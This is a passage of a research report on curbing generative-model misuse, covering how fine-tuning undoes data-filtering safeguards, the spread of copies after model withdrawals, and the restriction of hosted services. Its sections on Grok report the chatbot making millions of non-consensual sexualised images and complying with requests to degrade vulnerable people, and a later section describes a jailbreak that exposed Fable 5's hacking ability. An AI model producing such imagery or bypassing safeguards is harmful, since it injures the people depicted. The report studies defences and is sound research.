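Licence terms probably have more effect on companies than on anonymous individuals. A developer can realistically sue a business that builds an app on an open model, because the business can be found and has money to lose. A teenager who downloads a copy anonymously has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

Some developers also supply a separate safety filter with the weights, but anyone with a local copy can turn it off. The filter can still keep people from seeing images they don't want and help companies that want a safe product, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who wants to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

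### How much fine-tuning restores what a filter removed

Filtering the training data leaves no separate program to switch off, so restoring the missing ability requires more training. Researchers measure that training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

The strongest evidence that filtering lasts is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8–9% of the total. They tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology.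 They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards from earlier work, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one of those safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

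O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is much of an obstacle in itself. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more, and 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' training data. They think finding good material to train on may be harder. The collection they used for their attacks belongs to a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

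The filter also had two limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for instance from a web search. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than for general tendencies such as writing abuse. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic.

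*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make the protection stronger. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, the researchers also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They compared this method with filtering alone and with filtering followed by unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose an ability. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

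| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

After suppression during training, the largest model needed about 20 times as much further training to recover the suppressed capability as it would have without suppression. Its general performance changed little, though it became somewhat worse at biology. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. Recovery also took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the tokens used in that model's original training.

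Filtering alone looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study, where 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it, than in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The two results are not directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. A developer who reports that a safeguard lasts for a certain number of tokens therefore needs to say what the model could do after training on that many.

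Results for image models are less encouraging. These models can combine things they have seen only separately, so removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough to prevent them from generating such images. Child-safety groups recommend that developers also remove either images of children or adult content. Stability AI removed adult content for Stable Diffusion 2. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested removing images of children, using a harmless substitute for abuse imagery.

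Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering pictures of children out of training data give open-weight models no protection. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of these pictures, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions, and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Filtering made the unwanted result only slightly harder to get by prompting, and fine-tuning on 1,000 images roughly cancelled that protection. Fine-tuning could succeed even after a perfect filter. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues also note that other researchers later got explicit images out of Stable Diffusion 2.x, despite its filter.

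Unlearning might add some protection. Kamachee and colleagues describe most unlearning methods for image models as brittle, but cite one from 2025 that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on adult content and still let the model learn harmless subjects. Nobody has shown that this method would withstand years of effort by a determined community.

One reason filtering works better for biology than for adult images may be the supply of training data. Good data on making a biological weapon is scarce and takes expertise to assemble, while adult images are easy to find. If that is the reason, filtering is better suited to rare, specialised knowledge than to most of the misuse recorded since 2022.

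These experiments measure how hard it is for one person to restore an ability, but others may not have to repeat the work. On Civitai, a few thousand uploaders supplied the celebrity variants, which were downloaded millions of times. A teenager who could never retrain a filtered model can download someone else's adapter in minutes, so filtering protects against casual users only until someone shares a working adapter where they can find it.

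## What happened when downloadable tools were withdrawn

Since 2019, several developers have published a generative model, or data for training one, and later withdrawn it. Other people usually had copies online within days. The best count of later use comes from two research datasets of images of people, which researchers used hundreds of times after the creators retracted them. None of these withdrawals made the material unavailable. Whether they reduced misuse is mostly unknown, because hardly anyone tried to measure it.

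| Withdrawn | Time on offer | Reason given | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude (undressing app), June 2019 | 5 days | Likely misuse, overloaded servers | Copies within days |
| LAION-5B (training data), December 2023 | 21 months | Links to child abuse images | Models trained on it stayed in use |
| WizardLM-2 (text), April 2024 | Hours | A missed safety test | Copies within days |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images), August 2024 | 22 months | None | Copies downloaded millions of times a month |
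| VibeVoice (speech), September 2025 | 10 days | Uses outside the stated intent | Copies the same day |

### DeepNude and its successors

DeepNude was a desktop app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its makers launched it on a website on 23 June 2019 and took the site down on 28 June. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for the deepfake-tracking company Sensity, reports that the site had more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads in those five days.

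The news site Motherboard described DeepNude on 26 June, and the app's anonymous creator announced its withdrawal the next day. The creator cited overloaded servers as well as possible harm (Cole, 2019, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*). The creator expected copies to circulate, but wrote that "we don’t want to be the ones to sell it" (Thalen, 2019, *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*). On 19 July, the creators sold the DeepNude licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

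DeepNude's makers had more control over their app than most publishers of weights have. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) explains that each new installation downloaded the trained model, 2.1 gigabytes in three files, from a cloud server. The makers switched off that server and stopped activating new copies, which should have made any newly installed app useless. But everyone who had already installed DeepNude had the model on their disk, and some of them shared it bundled with the app.

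About a week after the withdrawal, The Register found hundreds of people sharing the $50 premium version and a chat server with more than 20,000 members devoted to the app. Programmers had fixed some of the app's frequent crashes and removed the mark that labelled its images as fake. These changes made the copies better suited to abuse than the original, although some carried malware.

Other programmers worked out how DeepNude operated and published their own versions of the code on GitHub. By 9 July GitHub had removed several, citing its ban on sexually obscene content (Slashdot, *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*, 2019). *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (Alptraum, 2019) reports that open-source copies had appeared on GitHub again by 16 July.

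On 11 July, 13 days after DeepNude's website closed, someone launched a bot on Telegram that did the same job. Ajder and colleagues think it probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The original needed a computer, preferably with a good graphics card. The bot processed photographs on its operator's servers, so anyone with a phone could send it one and get a fake nude back. The bot was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for a dozen "coins" that removed watermarks and let them skip the queue.

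By the end of July 2020 the bot's channels had about 100,000 members, who had publicly shared 104,852 of its images, nearly triple the total three months earlier. Ajder and colleagues used the number of images as a rough count of the women targeted, and warned that the real number was probably much higher because many users would have kept their images private. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* gives the researchers' estimate that people had uploaded photographs of more than 680,000 women. If that is right, the public channels showed about 15% of the abuse. In a poll of the bot's users, 70% said they were targeting private individuals and 16% said celebrities.

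These figures show that the withdrawal did not end this kind of abuse. They are weaker evidence that it had no effect, because nobody knows how many victims there would have been if the makers had kept selling and improving DeepNude. It is also unclear whether the bot's users were former DeepNude customers. About 70% of those who answered another poll lived in Russia or other former Soviet countries, and many had found the bot through advertising on VK, Russia's largest social network. The bot probably attracted new users as well as former DeepNude customers.

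Later counts are even larger. OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects press reports of similar bots with millions of users. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports that such bots were among the most sought-after services in an analysis of nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. But image generators had improved greatly by then, and operators no longer needed DeepNude's code. Even if the 2019 withdrawal had succeeded completely, it might have delayed these tools by only about three years, until Stability AI published Stable Diffusion.

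### VibeVoice

VibeVoice is a Microsoft speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices and imitate a voice from a recording. According to the project's official page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. Ten days later the company deleted the code from GitHub and the larger of the two VibeVoice models from Hugging Face.

On 5 September Microsoft explained that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe those uses. The model's documentation ruled out cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent and presenting generated speech as a genuine recording, so impersonation is a reasonable guess.

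In its first statement, preserved in a community copy of the code, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition for copies that people had already downloaded. On the official page, Microsoft now says only that it removed the code.

The person who made that copy had saved the code about two days before the deletion. They posted it on 4 September, the day Microsoft's version disappeared, along with backups of the models. Two days later they promised unofficial fine-tuning code. Microsoft had planned to release example training code but had not yet done so. In 2026 a community version on GitHub still offered the speech code and had added fine-tuning. A copy of the larger model, converted to work with a popular software library, was still on Hugging Face in August.

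Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. *VibeVoice-TTS*, the model's documentation, lists the larger model as disabled but still links to the smaller one. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed about 35,100 recent downloads of the smaller model. Later misuse of VibeVoice to imitate voices would not necessarily mean the withdrawal had failed, because it could have involved the smaller model, which Microsoft was still distributing.

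Microsoft continued to publish speech models. The same collection showed about 649,000 downloads of a much smaller model that Microsoft released in December 2025, about 18 times as many as for the older model. An official alternative may draw ordinary users away from a withdrawn tool, leaving fewer people looking for copies. The download counts aren't enough to test this idea, because they don't show what those users would otherwise have chosen, and nobody has published a count of VibeVoice's misuse from before or after September 2025.

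### WizardLM-2, LLaMA, LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Withdrawing a model within hours did not prevent copies either. In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers in China published the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it the same day. In an apology on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority (2024), they wrote that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for offensive or harmful output, and were completing it. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a news report that Microsoft's rules require an internal board to approve every model before publication.

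Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had put it on its service. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that OctoAI kept offering the model after Microsoft withdrew it and ran its own toxicity tests.

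WizardLM-2 probably added little risk. It was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had already published, and Mistral released its own fine-tuned version a few days later. The case is more useful as evidence of how quickly copies spread. Enthusiasts and hosting companies download a promising new model as soon as it appears, so copies can survive even a deletion that nobody anticipated.

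Microsoft released an image generator called Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). After it disappeared from Hugging Face, a user re-uploaded an exact copy there, noting that the original had an MIT licence. That licence lets anyone redistribute the files, so a developer who chooses it gives up the simplest legal argument for having copies removed.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, under a licence that forbade approved researchers to pass the weights on. About a week later, someone on a public message board shared the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta then used copyright notices to get copies removed. GitHub, for example, took down a project that helped people download the weights. Such notices work on law-abiding companies that host files, but a file-sharing network has no central host to receive one. In July 2023, Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to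 download, which left little reason to pursue the remaining copies.

LAION-5B had been public for 21 months when its creators withdrew it over the abuse material. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of it. The withdrawal did not change any of those models. It also left the pictures on the websites that hosted them, because LAION-5B consists of links and captions. The cleaned version later gave developers who still needed such a dataset a better one.

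In the same month, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published in October 2022, from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Hawkins and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads of the model for January 2025, so these came from copies on the same site. Some were probably automatic downloads by other software, and one month's figure can't show whether the removal reduced use, but it does show that the model remained very easy to get.

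### Hundreds of uses of retracted data

The most careful count of use after a withdrawal covers two datasets for training software to recognise people. MS-Celeb-1M is a collection of face photographs that Microsoft published, and DukeMTMC is video recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators retracted both in 2019, after critics objected that the datasets included people without their consent and helped develop surveillance.

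In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan collected papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it. They read about a fifth of those papers to see which had used the data, and searched for surviving copies of the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available in two places | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
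| GitHub projects offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up from the sample gives about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in the year after the retractions. Peng and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds, because they could not find every derived dataset and mostly did not look outside published research.

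DukeMTMC had the higher count even though its original had disappeared. Researchers mostly used a derived version made up of images of people cropped from the video, which suited the popular task of recognising the same person on different cameras. An earlier count by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC's data since its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. A developer who deletes only the original can therefore miss the version that most people use. Modified language models spread in a similar way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each modified model an average of 2.4 times.

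By contrast, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets and found no machine-learning system that used them. But a search by name misses any project that does not mention its training data prominently, and the study also cites the projects that Peng and colleagues found.

Peng and colleagues say a retraction might work by making the data hard to get or by telling people to stop using it. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not clearly tell people to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not on the dataset's page, which stopped working. Retractions often go unexplained. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a study of six prominent retractions, three of which gave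 no reason.

Taking down a dataset's website can also remove the terms that restrict its use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence, which banned redistribution and commercial use, disappeared along with the official website. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects with models trained on the data, and 18 of them had licences that allowed commercial use. Many of the developers may have ignored the restriction anyway, but newcomers could no longer read it on the official site. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators explicitly announce a retraction wherever people can still find the data or its derivatives, and that conferences check whether submitted papers use retracted data.

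Continued use is not always harmful. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) openly used a derived version of MS-Celeb-1M, after its retraction, to study whether face recognition identifies people more easily when their photographs are in the training data. This was research on the privacy problem that had led to criticism of the dataset. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical study of LAION-5B's predecessor, opposes retraction partly on the grounds that outside researchers need access to such datasets to find their faults. It prefers a licence that limits them to research.

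The counts also lack a counterfactual. Many researchers carried on after the retractions, but use might have grown faster without them. Researchers also differ from people who make fake nudes. They publish under their own names, so reviewers and colleagues can hold them to account, which should make a clear public signal more effective. But they are skilled and persistent enough to find a copy, which a casual user may not be.

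### What a withdrawal still achieves

Whether a tool stays unavailable depends mainly on how many people downloaded it first. If *N* people have a copy and each has a chance *q* of reposting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

Suppose one downloader in 10,000 (an invented figure) reposts a withdrawn tool. After 100 downloads, there is a 99% chance that no copy appears. After DeepNude's 95,000 downloads, that chance is less than one in 10,000. A quick withdrawal can therefore succeed if hardly anyone has noticed the release, but WizardLM-2 suggests that a few hours is already too long for a model from a well-known company.

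**Fewer casual users** is the most plausible benefit of withdrawing a tool once copies exist. DeepNude's website offered a working app to anyone who had read about it in the news. After the withdrawal, people had to find a copy and risk installing malware. The one suggestive comparison is that the website had 95,000 downloads in five days, while the Telegram bot's channels took about a year to gain a similar number of members. But the website got sudden publicity, joining a channel is not the same as downloading an app, and nobody counted the people who used other copies. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow would-be users after a withdrawal and see how many gave up, which none of the studies of these cases did.

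**Losing updates and support** should make a withdrawn tool less useful over time, but in the two best-documented cases, volunteers took over that work. They repaired DeepNude within about a week, and they supplied training code for VibeVoice when Microsoft had released none. Abandonment may matter more for a tool that few people care about or that is too expensive for volunteers to develop further.

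**A public signal** is the only one of these benefits for which we have a substantial count, and the result is discouraging. But the retractions counted gave users no clear instruction, so we can infer little from the result about what an explicit one would do. Microsoft's note about VibeVoice was more open about misuse, but it did not ask people to delete their copies or ask hosts to remove theirs.

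**Lower legal exposure** benefits the developer even if withdrawing the tool helps no one else. A company that stops distributing a tool adds no new downloads for which it might be held responsible, though it may still have to answer for earlier ones. This was probably a small consideration for DeepNude's makers in 2019, because new laws then targeted people who shared fake images. Virginia, for example, extended its ban on revenge pornography to deepfakes that July. Laws such as Arkansas's 2025 act, which lets the state sue developers who lack reasonable safeguards, give companies a stronger reason to withdraw a tool as soon as they learn of misuse. No study has measured how much such laws influence the decision.

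## Whether restricting a hosted service reduces misuse

The provider of a hosted model can change or stop every copy, which Microsoft could not do with the copies of VibeVoice on other people's computers. In January 2026 xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after people had used it to make millions of sexualised images. Such images soon became much rarer on X, the social network where Grok had been posting them, but Grok's app and website still produced them in private. Nobody has measured whether misuse fell overall. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide within hours of a government order, but nobody has published a measure of misuse for that case either.

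### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. It has a public account on X and answers people who mention it in a post. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website, and in December it introduced image editing on X. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited image would appear publicly below it.

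*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that with earlier tools, an abuser had to find a capable one, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X, an abuser could do all four with a single reply.

Use surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times. The article also estimates how many were sexualised and reports a second estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group. *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (The Star, 2026) gives a count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher,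 and Indicator quotes one by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. The earliest large sample is in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics.

| Counted by | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | The images it observed | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |
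| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 random images | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in all |
| The New York Times | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million in all |
| Oh | 5–6 January | 24 hours of images | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

The three largest studies used AI models to sort the pictures. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and the Times reporters reviewed a selection.

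Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. That is probably too low, unless it is based on a stricter definition, because the Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour over the period and CCDH's about 11,400.

None of the three large studies measured NCII exactly. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, and Bouchaud counted images of people in minimal attire, whether or not the person was real or had consented. Still, much of the material was probably non-consensual. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. CIR's *Grok’d* covered only abusive requests. Of the 1,625 it examined from 7 January, 72% concerned images of women.

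CCDH based its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 found in its sample. The true number could be about a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone, and the group also had to judge ages by appearance.

In Oh's comparison, the other leading websites for AI undressing averaged 79 new images an hour on the same day, so Grok was posting about 85 times as many. Those sites exist for this purpose, but Grok was free, easy to use and already in front of X's users. This supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument that convenience affects how much abuse occurs, although the comparison leaves out images people made elsewhere and kept private.

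### Two limits and the fall on X

X's first limit, on 8–9 January, restricted Grok's image features on the network to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still generate images in the standalone app without subscribing. Lawmakers and victims called the limit insulting and ineffective, according to Nolan (2026).

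On 14 January X announced a second limit, which applied to subscribers too. Euronews (2026) reports that X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, was investigating X.

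AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the best before-and-after comparison because it repeats Bouchaud's measure. On 13–14 January, less than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half in late December.

The payment rule alone does not easily explain the fall in the sexualised share of images. Subscribers had made only 22% of images before the rule, so it should have reduced the total number. But it would have lowered the sexualised share only if subscribers were less likely than other users to request such images. AI Forensics infers that xAI had also added safeguards. If so, some of them were working by the time X announced them.

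A rough calculation shows how large the combined effect could be. Suppose that subscribers went on making as many images as before, that nobody new subscribed, and that the share in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%. The number of such images would then fall to

0.22 × (10 ÷ 53) ≈ 4%

of its earlier level. Nobody has checked these assumptions. The fashion that Musk started might also have faded by itself, and bad publicity or the threat of prosecution may have put some users off. But a fall this fast, days after X removed most users' access, is hard to explain without the limits.

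Fontana and colleagues measured how much misuse remained a month later. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March and collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

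Comparing this 3% with Bouchaud's 53% would exaggerate the fall. Bouchaud counted every picture of a lightly dressed person, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests that Grok fulfilled. They have no figures of their own from before the limits and do not say whether abuse rose or fell. They may also have missed some of the worst cases, because X or its users could have deleted those pictures before the team analysed them.

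The two studies suggest that people were making far fewer images of any kind. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image, while only 2.5% of conversations in the later sample contained an image Grok had made. The first figure covers requests and the second covers results, so some of the difference could be requests that Grok refused, but those refusals would also mean the restriction was working.

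The remaining abuse came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of the cases. If the first limit was working, these users were paying customers whom X could have identified and suspended, but X evidently did not do so often enough to stop them. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day it appeared in more than 6% of the conversations with images.

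### What Grok still produced in private

Conger and colleagues report that the limits on X did not extend to Grok's app or website. Even on X, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters tested the chatbot directly, outside its public account. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, it produced them for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. When they repeated the test on 27–28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

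The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. The test can't measure how often real users made such images, since the reporters chose the prompts, but it shows that someone who could no longer make them on X had an easy alternative from the same company. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

They also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused, so the difference was in the safeguards each company had chosen. Before the scandal, xAI had deliberately allowed adult video in its Grok Imagine generator. In November 2025, Grok Imagine already accounted for 12.7% of the discussion of video models in Kamachee and colleagues' sample of adult Reddit communities, though its share was larger in ordinary communities.

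AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from Grok's own service in January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The images in them were much more explicit than those on X. The collection may not represent private use, and much of the adult material may have shown invented people. Some images in the collection showed people who appeared to be children, and AI Forensics reported those cases to the French authorities.

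The problem lasted at least until June. A Wired investigation quoted by Social Media Today reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, including non-consensual ones. Users had recently shared some of them on X, so abusive material made elsewhere could still return to the platform.

AI Forensics points to European law as the reason xAI restricted X first. The Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, covered X but not Grok's separate website and apps. Pressure under that law could push the company to clean up the public feed without restricting the private service. Removing public images from X was still valuable, even if some users carried on in private, because images do more harm when strangers and the victim's acquaintances see them.

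It is not known how many users carried on. Some may have moved to the app or to undressing sites, while others, who had joined in because it took only a single reply, may have stopped. xAI's records could show how many moved to the app. In late 2025, Fontana's team asked X for data on Grok under a provision of the Digital Services Act for researchers, but X refused. Hosting makes misuse easier to measure, but usually only for the company that runs the service.

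### The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the US government forced its next restriction. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

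Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, describes a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The script got its last reply at 9:57 pm and an error message at 9:59, about four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Other users may have lost access slightly earlier or later. Anthropic's weaker models stayed available.

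The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards and could expose the model's hacking ability. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department that people could misuse the models this way (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)).

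Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the danger. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

This is an argument about marginal risk. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could use another company's model instead of Fable 5, so the suspension did little against that technique. The government may have feared that the technique would also work on more serious flaws. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's description of a weakness in its own product.

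Anthropic also objected to the standard itself. It wrote that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt the release of frontier models.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

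The reported changes are mostly procedural. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lists promises to let federal authorities test frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. These measures could lead to better safeguards later, but users can't learn from them how Fable 5's own safeguards changed between 12 June and 1 July.

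The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model from customers in every country on the same day, if the weights haven't been stolen. It doesn't show whether misuse fell, because no one has published counts of attacks using the model before, during or after the suspension. Even with those counts, the three days of public use before the suspension would be a poor baseline, and researchers would also need to count attackers who switched to other models.

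### Galactica, whose weights were already public

Closing a hosted service achieves much less when people can also download the model. In November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and other reference material. Galactica was meant to help researchers summarise and write about science, but it also produced convincing text full of errors and invented references. Meta took the demonstration down after three days of criticism but left the weights available to download.

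Taking down the Galactica website removed the easiest way to try the model in a browser, but anyone who could run the weights could still generate the same false text or set up another website for others.

### Lawful users and the people who decide

Restricting a hosted model also affects people who were not misusing it. X's first limit restricted image editing on the network to subscribers, which shut out other users even if their requests were harmless. The Fable 5 suspension cut off ordinary customers worldwide and took Mythos 5 from the vetted defenders who were using it to find software flaws. The partial restoration in late June covered only American organisations, so defenders abroad waited longer, even if their work protected software that Americans also used.

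The owner of a hosted service, and any government with power over that owner, can restrict what everyone else does with the model. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law requiring a fair process and technical evidence. Kahn reports suspicions that the directive was partly meant to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought the directive on itself by advertising its models as dangerous.

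If Anthropic had published the weights, no official could have withdrawn Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, for good reasons or bad. Kapoor and colleagues value open models for this protection against concentrated power, but it would also have protected anyone who was using Fable 5 to attack software.

The Grok case shows the opposite danger, a provider that can stop misuse but is slow to do so. Regulators can at least identify the company responsible and order it to act. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, written in the week in December when a European ban on AI undressing tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed the new rule or should have enforced those it already had. Vergnolle sees the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test.

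## Whether takedowns by hosts reduce misuse or move it

Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, opened days later. When that site closed in May 2025, posts increased on other forums. Civitai banned models of real people the same month, and users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face. Takedowns clearly move some misuse, but how much they stop is much less certain, because most of the counts come from sites that gained activity and leave out what the closed ones lost.

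### Reddit's ban and the site that followed

On 7 February 2018, Reddit closed its deepfakes forum, where members used machine learning to make fake pornographic videos. The forum was only weeks old but had nearly 90,000 subscribers, according to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). The same day, Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and closed older forums where people had shared Photoshopped fakes for years. Discord, Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat had banned sexual deepfakes within the previous week.

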